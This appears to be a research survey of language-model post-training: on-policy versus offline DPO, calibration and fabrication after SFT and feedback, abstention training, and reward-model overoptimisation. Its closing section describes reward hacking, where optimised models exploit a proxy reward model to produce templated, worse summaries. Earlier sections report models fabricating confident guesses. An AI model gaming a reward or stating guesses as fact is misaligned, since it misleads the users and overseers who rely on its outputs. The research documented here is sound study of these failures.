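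For the on-policy version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on new pairs made from the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings, so only the pairs differed. The researchers sampled all the summaries in one batch before training, so the pairs were on-policy at the start and became slightly off-policy as the model changed. They repeated each run with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 posts.

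When both versions started from the SFT model, the on-policy version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. On-policy training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, even though the reward model had seen no additional human data. A second pass of ordinary DPO helped less, so extra training steps don't explain this improvement.

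The researchers had tuned ordinary DPO until it scored well above earlier published results, so the baseline was strong. To check whether on-policy training was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, they also measured the models on the regularised likelihood objective from their theory, which involves no judge. On-policy training improved that too.

### Explanations for the gap

At least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues examined six explanations, several of them from earlier work.

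One hypothesis is that feedback on a model's own samples is inherently more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model only predicts labels for those samples from the old comparisons, so it is unclear how the samples would help. They didn't test this objection directly, and it concerns only the information the samples add. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so samples that add no information could still make training more effective.

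Another explanation concerns coverage, the range of replies in the preference data. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that offline methods such as DPO need wider coverage than on-policy RLHF. Without it, offline methods can't reliably keep the model close to its reference, as in the example with three replies. Three of the five researchers who proved this also worked on the Pythia experiments, where they accept that coverage matters but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding a proper KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and both versions in their experiment used the same form of regularisation. SimPO, which uses no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks.

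On-policy samples might also make the optimisation easier, as Xu and colleagues argue. Even redundant information can help, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier when it already has only one solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding posts from the SFT dataset. This nearly tripled the number of posts used for on-policy training but barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might instead make better use of varied data. OpenAI's comparisons involve summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. With this data, on-policy training from the SFT model only matched ordinary DPO, but it still improved a model already trained with DPO.

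The tie suggests that some of the original gap came from training ordinary DPO on other models' summaries. When both replies in each pair came from the starting model, scoring a new batch of its samples gave no advantage in the first round. However, GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, which may have helped ordinary DPO.

Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that reward models generalize better than language models to unfamiliar replies. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward: a separate score for the whole reply, the sum of a language model's token log-probabilities, and the reward implied by a DPO model. They used each to pick the best of several new summaries. The separate score worked best and the DPO reward worst. But the three ranked in the same order on held-out comparisons like those used in training. The separate reward model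 was therefore more accurate in general, not just on unfamiliar replies. This leaves open why the same network learns more from the same comparisons when it scores whole replies.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that a good reply is easier to recognise than to write. If so, a good reward function is simpler than a good language model. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so 93,000 comparisons may be enough to learn to judge summaries but too few to learn to write them directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all language models.

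This is consistent with the theorem because both methods can still express the same functions. But training tends to find simple functions, and a function that is simple as a reward may be complicated as a language model. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, RLHF gives the same result as direct training restricted to models that are optimal for simple rewards. The only convenient way they know to impose that restriction is to learn a reward first and then optimise it.

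Writing the reward as a sum over tokens, as DPO does, makes the function harder to learn. A reward model scores a reply, such as a list of career ideas, after seeing all of it. A language model must assign a probability to the first word, and the right probability depends on the quality of every list that could follow. Taking logarithms of a language model's probabilities gives a reward, but turning a reward into a language model requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

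If judging summaries is easy, a small reward model should do it well. In the experiments, reward models much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and much larger ones were not discernibly better.

The gap should also shrink when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which take little planning to write. They set a limit of five tokens and used GPT-4o to write and rank the training pairs. On-policy training improved the DPO model's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

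The next experiment made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many of the words in a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A simple general rule can't predict this score, because it depends on the wording of one summary per post. A judge that had memorised all those summaries could also write them out. On-policy training brought no improvement, but a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model could still improve.

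Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out the alternatives. Two-word summaries leave little room for a model's own samples to differ from the pairs in the dataset, so on-policy samples would add little under almost any explanation. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a summary it isn't given. Its scores may be too inaccurate to improve anything, whether or not judging is normally easier than writing. The explanation also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough human comparisons, but the gap stayed constant over the amounts tested. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small to show the effect. They say only that, of the explanations they considered, they found the least evidence against this one.

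### Whether the samples have to be fresh

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, instead attribute the advantage to on-policy sampling itself. They compared online and offline training on four public datasets, using language models with 770 million parameters. In place of people, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters to relabel all the comparisons and evaluate the results. Both approaches used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies in a pair.

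Tang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. On-policy training generally did better at the same distance and reached a higher peak on every dataset. Its lead was large for summarisation and helpful replies, and smaller for harmless replies and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. On-policy training had this lead even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and just one for on-policy training.

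The researchers then saved every pair that an on-policy run had generated, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The replies and labels were the same as in the on-policy run, but on most datasets training on them worked hardly better than training on the original comparisons. Chatbot Arena was the main exception. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data didn't have to be fully up to date.

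This is difficult to explain by the reward model alone, because a separate preference model had labelled all the shuffled pairs. If the preference model's judgments were what mattered, offline training on them should have worked well. Continual sampling can't be essential everywhere either, since Swamy and colleagues got their improvement from a single batch.

A further test by Tang and colleagues may reconcile these results. They built several offline datasets from replies written at different points in an on-policy run. Pairs written by the fully trained model were of high quality but improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairs with at least one reply from the SFT model improved it much more. The batch in Swamy and colleagues' experiment also came from the model at the start of training, whereas many of the shuffled pairs came from later models that wrote quite differently. A model may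 therefore learn most from judgments of replies close to those it currently writes, even if the replies are not regenerated at every step.

Tang and colleagues also found that one language model can judge replies better than another yet write worse ones. To test judgment, they checked which reply in a pair each model had made more probable relative to the SFT model. Models trained offline picked the better reply 60 to 70 percent of the time. The on-policy models were right slightly less than half the time on the same pairs, yet they wrote better replies. Increasing model size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in writing quality only slowly.

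The staleness of the data seemed to matter less without negative examples. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the better reply in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as fresh samples. This may be because making a reply less probable teaches the model little once it has stopped writing that reply, but they didn't test that.

Tajwar and colleagues found that the value of fresh samples, like that of negative examples, depends on the task. More frequent sampling helped when the starting model rarely wrote the best replies, but made little difference when the best replies were of ordinary length. In the tasks where it helped, on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO or PPO, so negative examples and fresh samples seem to complement each other. Results on their real preference data again resembled those on the harder tasks. The narrower gap on Chatbot Arena could mean that its best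 replies were already close to what the SFT model wrote, but Tang and colleagues didn't investigate this.

All these experiments used models as the final judges. They show that, for models that are small by current standards, on-policy training is better at satisfying a stand-in for human preferences. None of them measured how much of the difference users would notice.

### On-policy samples when answers can be checked

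In mathematics, automatic checks provide new information about every sample, so on-policy training may help more than it does when a reward model has to extrapolate from a fixed set of human comparisons.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, used such checks to shorten the working that reasoning models write before an answer. The model attempts each question several times, and the program keeps the attempts that are correct and at most 3,500 tokens long. The model then trains on these with essentially the ordinary SFT loss, and the process repeats with fresh attempts. Reinforcement learning reduces to this procedure if kept attempts earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, with no KL penalty and no subtraction of the average reward, so that rejected attempts have no effect on the model.

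The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. ThinkPrune uses the same rule for correctness and length but a fuller reinforcement learning objective. CRST is a form of SFT on a fixed set of concise solutions.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 59.0% | 10,178 |
| CRST | 55.6% | 7,892 |
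| ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 |

To isolate the effect of fresh samples, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure on a 7-billion-parameter model, but generated enough attempts for 50 training steps at a time. They collected seven sets in sequence, with the same filter. Replies became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from on-policy data rather than the reinforcement learning objective.

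They call their method reward-free, but the filter is a reward of 1 or 0. The experiment shows that negative examples and a KL penalty were unnecessary for this task, but it does not show that training would work without judging the replies. The models could already solve many of the problems and only needed to favour their shorter solutions. Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that negative examples matter least when good replies are already fairly common, as they were here.

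Developers also cannot assume that the same simplification would work for human preferences. They would have to filter with a learned reward model, and would still need a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. The sensitivity to 50-step-old data may also be specific to this task, since a single batch was enough to improve summarisation.

### New prompts and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. They tested the models on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones, such as news articles for models trained to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF models did better on new prompts, and their advantage grew as the prompts became less like the training data. But their replies to any one prompt varied much less than those of the SFT models. Language models again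 did most of the judging.

In mathematics, SFT can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than reinforcement learning does. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its accuracy rose from 48.1 percent to 62.4 percent with SFT and to 63.5 percent with reinforcement learning. When each model had 100 attempts at every problem, the SFT model solved 66.0 percent and the reinforcement learning model 73.9 percent. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, fell from 2.45 to 0.85 with SFT and to 1.35 with reinforcement learning.

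Entropy should fall somewhat as a model improves, because correct attempts at a problem all end in the same answer. But the reinforcement learning model was slightly more accurate than the SFT model and still gave more varied answers. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT on a single reference solution per problem, which doesn't encourage other valid approaches. Their result is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding, because variety in the final answers to mathematics problems is different from variety in the wording and content of open-ended replies.

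*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about unfamiliar tasks. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. A navigation task gave similar results. Some SFT before reinforcement learning was still useful, because the original model didn't reliably produce answers in a format that a program could check.

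Later work suggests that much of this failure comes from how developers run SFT. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, point out that if every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still reproduce every demonstration. When they varied the instructions during SFT, the models could follow new rules. When they also added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that performance on unfamiliar problems peaked early in SFT and then declined. Reinforcement learning afterwards restored most of the lost performance. These experiments all used tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether users would prefer the replies.

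### Forgetting

A model can also lose abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. While Khan and colleagues ran SFT on MATH, the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 66.9 percent to 45.2 percent. Stopping after 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, when the loss on held-out MATH solutions was lowest, would have helped only partly, because accuracy on the science questions had already dropped to 52.3 percent.

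Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor* for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In their experiments, the amount a model forgot depended on how far training had moved it from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many models can solve the new task equally well, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it reinforces replies the model already writes. SFT moves the model toward whatever the demonstrations contain, which may be much further away. For a small artificial task, they constructed demonstrations that solved the task while staying as close as possible to the original model. A model trained on these with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

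Khan and colleagues' method, TMS, creates demonstrations of this kind without a reward model or an answer checker. It runs SFT once and saves ten versions of the model along the way. It then retrains the original model on replies written by those versions, mixed with the original demonstrations at a weight of 25 percent. The resulting model got 62.8 percent on MATH and solved 74.0 percent of the problems within 100 attempts, almost the same as with reinforcement learning. It also lost less of its other abilities than with ordinary SFT, though reinforcement learning preserved them best.

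## Measurements of confidence and fabrication before and after each stage

The experiments so far measured which replies people prefer and how many problems a model solves. A model could do well on both and still mislead users about how far to trust it. To check for this, researchers measure how closely its confidence matches its accuracy and how often it makes things up.

### How researchers measure confidence calibration

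Measuring a model's calibration takes many answers, because a single answer given with 80 percent confidence is either right or wrong. Researchers sort the answers by confidence into groups, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The table shows the calculation for an invented test of 100 questions, using three groups.

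| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 10 points | 2.0 |

The ECE is 9.5 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the top group and underconfident in the bottom one, but ECE adds the two gaps regardless of direction.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores are useless. The model got 71 questions right, so if it had given every answer 71 percent confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but a user would have had no idea which answers to check. Researchers often also report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In this example it would be 50 percent, the same as guessing at random.

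*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the confidence and accuracy of two models on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. On questions where GPT-4's average confidence was 96 percent, it was right 93 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar confidence.

Those confidences were token probabilities, which are easy to read when the model chooses between listed options. In free text, a model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is low even if the answer never changes. Researchers can instead sample many replies and group them by meaning. Asking the model to state its confidence also avoids the problem, but the model has learned to write that statement as it learned to write other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. For example, a model might give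 an answer in only 60 percent of its samples but state complete confidence in it every time.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, so this result seems to count against the claim that imitation leaves models miscalibrated and feedback corrects them.

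However, the argument about imitation is mainly about the decision to answer, ask or abstain, and a multiple-choice test removes that decision by listing the possible answers and requiring one of them. The shop's model from the refund example wrote "Tuesday" as often as refunds went out on a Tuesday. Its ECE would be close to zero on a multiple-choice test with the days of the week as options, but customers would still get a guess stated as fact.

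A post-trained model with distorted token probabilities might still be better at declining questions it can't answer. Developers who want to know how a product behaves therefore have to measure both how accurate its token probabilities are and how well it declines such questions.

### How feedback training distorts the probabilities

GPT-4's post-training included both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's comparison can't show which of them made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages better by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B, one with only pretraining, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The pretrained and SFT models were fairly well calibrated when answers with the same meaning counted as one, but the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated.

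The paper's explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a proper loss, meaning one that, like log loss on text, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. DPO instead fits people's choices between replies, which doesn't encourage accurate probabilities for the answers.

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration even when every reward is accurate. Suppose a pretrained model gives the likelier of two possible answers a probability of 60 percent, and over many such questions that answer is right 60 percent of the time. Developers then train the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish the questions it has right from those it has wrong, the likelier answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of the likelier answer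 by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Its probability rises to 92 percent, but it is still right only 60 percent of the time.

The user gets better answers, since a sampled reply is now right 58 percent of the time instead of 52 percent. Picking the likelier answer nearly every time is sensible if only right answers count. But the probability now reflects how often the model picks an answer, and is no longer a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

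In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with prompts that imply the right probabilities. In one prompt, someone draws a marble blindly from 98 blue ones and 99 red ones. GPT-4o continued with "red" 99.7 percent of the time, though the right figure is just over 50 percent. On such prompts, eight open pretrained models put between 30 and 54 percent of their probability on the two colours and the rest on other continuations, while their instruction-tuned versions put 54 to 100 percent on the colours. Instruction tuning had taught the models to answer the question, but it also concentrated their answers too much. The comparison can't show which training stage was responsible, because the tuned models had gone through various mixtures of SFT and feedback and were also explicitly asked to match the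 numbers.

A model's wording can also become overconfident. Lovering and colleagues note that earlier work found reward-based fine-tuning made models favour phrases such as "I am certain" over "maybe".

### Repairs, and some contrary results

Developers can correct much of this miscalibration after post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a post-trained model's confidence using a pretrained model as a reference. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO, the method cut expected calibration error (ECE) on medical questions from 25.2 percent to 5.4 percent. For GPT-4o, ECE fell from 21.2 percent to 7.0 percent, even though the reference was Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

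*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares a DPO version of OLMo 2 7B with three corrected versions. One uses temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme through a single setting. The other two use further fine-tuning aimed at calibration. All three improved on plain DPO, and one of the fine-tuned versions had the lowest error. If a single setting helps, part of the damage is a change of scale, and the model's more confident answers may still be more reliable than its less confident ones.

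Such corrections help only if someone reads the corrected number, and a chatbot's user normally sees only the reply, which the correction does not change. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes another correction of this kind and warns that better calibration could lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

Feedback doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the pretrained versions. This held for models of different sizes and three methods of estimating confidence. The result is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 result, but the comparison again covers all of post-training, not just feedback. A pretrained model may also do badly because it doesn't follow the test's instructions.

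SFT also has mixed effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures whether a model's low-confidence answers are its worse ones, before SFT, after one pass through the data and after full training. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the ranking by confidence is perfect, 0 if it is no better than random and negative if it is worse. Unlike ECE, the ratio depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size.

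| Confidence score | Task | Before SFT | One pass | Full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | English to Afrikaans | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Average token probability | Reading comprehension | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Average token probability | School mathematics | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sum over a beam search | English to Afrikaans | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Sum over a beam search | Reading comprehension | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.24 |

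The beam search score uses several candidate answers that the model develops side by side. SFT made it more informative for translation but actively misleading for reading comprehension. Anyone who relies on such a score therefore needs to recheck it on their task after fine-tuning.

Most of these models are small, open and at least a year old. The systems people now use also tend to write out their reasoning before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that this alone can break calibration, because the model can't predict at the start which answers its reasoning will lead to.

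### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Goldberg argued that SFT on demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know trains it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?"

The researchers first tested what the model knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, as happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

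The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce everything, and the unknown facts had done real harm. A simple formula fits the results for test accuracy:

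accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half of the data is unknown, the formula gives 36.4 percent when the model has learned all of the data and 40.6 percent when it has learned only the known half. The relationship was similar, though weaker, for kinds of fact that didn't appear in the training data, so learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

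When the researchers trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the early stopping point to 25.8 percent after 50 passes. Accuracy on the test questions that the original model had answered most reliably fell from 95.6 percent to 55.8 percent.

That drop supports the practical warning but only part of Goldberg's argument. He expected a model to make up answers to questions it could never answer correctly, but this model got questions wrong that it could previously answer. The models in the main experiment were also not trained to abstain, so every lost answer became a wrong one. Forgetting could explain much of this, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a formal law of forgetting. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on questions with very short answers.

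A model trained only on the facts it knew best got 40.5 percent of the test questions right, compared with 43.6 percent for one trained on facts that the original model got right only some of the time. Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but it can leave replies further from what people prefer. OpenAI trained its SFT models for 16 passes because contractors' ratings kept improving, and nobody has shown whether the extra passes also made those models less accurate.

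Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to Goldberg's argument in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It then responds to new unfamiliar questions with a blind guess of that kind.

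Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, each on a different set of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

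When a model trained on ordinary demonstrations doesn't know the answer to a free-text trivia question, it guesses a plausible name or date. The model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. SFT therefore teaches fabrication, roughly as Goldberg described, if the demonstrations answer questions that the model can't. But this comes from the demonstrations, and the same loss can teach a better habit with different ones.

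### InstructGPT's fabrication rates

OpenAI's own results seem to contradict the claim that SFT causes fabrication and feedback cures it. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors check replies to closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where the reply should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 made something up in 41 percent of cases and InstructGPT in 21 percent. OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also includes the SFT models, and gives rates for all model sizes combined of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent for SFT and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT. The post and the paper differ on InstructGPT, but with either figure the SFT models fabricated less than half as often as InstructGPT.

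Most of the improvement over GPT-3 came with imitation, and the models with feedback training lost some of it. This is consistent with the theory, because in a closed-domain task the contractor and the model work from the same text. The demonstrations contain nothing that only the contractor knows, so a model that imitates them learns to stick to the text.

Length may also matter, since the contractors' demonstrations were very short and a short reply has less room for invention. OpenAI's instructions to labellers could have contributed too. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on rankings made under the earlier instructions could score a useful reply highly despite an invented detail. OpenAI didn't test any of these explanations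 separately.

The order is different on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the results for the 175 billion parameter models when the prompt contained six sample questions with answers. Specially trained models graded the replies.

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
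| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RLHF without pretraining updates | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Nearly half of the SFT model's true replies were uninformative, in the way "I have no comment" is, so it hadn't simply learned to answer everything. InstructGPT gave far more replies that were both true and informative, though the gain depended on model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, 28.5 percent of its replies were both, barely more than the SFT model's 26.7 percent. The gain also depended on the grader, since human raters found only a small improvement over GPT-3.

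A model does well on closed-domain tasks if it adds nothing to the source text, and on TruthfulQA if it rejects a common misconception and says something useful instead. Feedback training evidently led InstructGPT to offer more information, which helped its results on TruthfulQA and may have hurt them on summaries.

### Training on abstentions

If unfamiliar demonstrations teach a model what to do when it doesn't know the answer, developers can use them to teach it to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model didn't know half of the facts, and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know". The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

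| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels reduced right answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The longer training also did less damage, and the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer stayed at 61.8 percent.

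For a model to learn when to abstain, the abstentions in its training data have to match what that model knows. Kang and colleagues trained one model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another with the same number of abstentions placed without regard to familiarity. The first abstained more often as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate throughout.

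This makes the check on the model's knowledge important. Gekhman and colleagues compared their check, which samples many answers, with asking the model for the probability that a given answer is true. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered more of the questions labelled unknown by the probability method than of those labelled unknown by sampling, which suggests that sampling is the better check. However, sampling takes a lot of computation, at 170 answers per question, and is much harder to apply to long replies that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Llama 3's developers nevertheless followed the same principle, trying to keep their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

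### Rewarding calibration directly

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain, depending on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could score higher but never lower. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. Under the second rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the answer is more than 60 percent likely to be right.

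A learned reward model can undermine this, because its scores for replies with unfamiliar claims are also guesses. In the same experiments, reward models trained only on correct replies to unfamiliar questions learned to score unfamiliar replies as correct, even when they were false. A language model trained on such scores would be rewarded for fabricating. Kang and colleagues therefore trained conservative reward models, which avoid overestimating unfamiliar replies, and used them to train models that write biographies and plot summaries. These models' replies were more reliably factual than those of models trained with SFT or with reinforcement learning using an ordinary reward model.

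Abstention is all or nothing, but a reward can also apply to a stated level of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model give an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty, the Brier score, from the usual reward for being right:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is highest when c equals p, which gives p². For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60 percent, but only 0.20 if it states 100 percent. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would not favor accurate confidence. Because p² rises with p, the model still gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

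Log loss would also encourage accurate confidence, but combining it with a reward of 1 for being right can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also earns 0, but the uncertain one earns 0.25.

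Feedback therefore harms calibration when it rewards the answer and ignores how sure the model is, as preference comparisons and pass-or-fail checks usually do. It improves calibration when wrong answers are penalized more heavily the more confident the model is, or when the model is trained to abstain on questions it has answered wrongly. Both methods require someone to know the right answer, which is feasible for trivia and mathematics but not for open-ended requests, such as one for five ideas about regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

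## Experiments on training against an imperfect judge

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training against it also makes the replies it has overrated more common. With enough training, those replies predominate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely avoids this problem because it has no score to raise, although it copies the faults in its demonstrations.

### Overoptimised summaries

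Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an early version of their summarisation reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some models stayed close to the SFT baseline and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the ones Reddit posters had written. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them better, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

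One heavily optimised model wrote almost every summary to the same template. Its summaries of posts by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics and a tenant with a broken fridge both said that someone "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks, a list of harms and a plea for change. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. The reward model had probably not been trained on text like this, so it had not learned to give such summaries low scores.

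### Replacing people with a gold model

Measuring each point on this curve precisely takes many human comparisons, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6 billion parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2 billion parameter language model against each proxy. Since the gold model could score any reply, they could see when the proxy's score diverged from the "true" score.

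They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 replies, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

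Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages follow smooth curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the SFT model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The coefficient α controls how quickly the gold score rises, and β controls how strongly the gains shrink with distance. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for n up to 60,000.

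The table works out the reinforcement learning formula for invented coefficients, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
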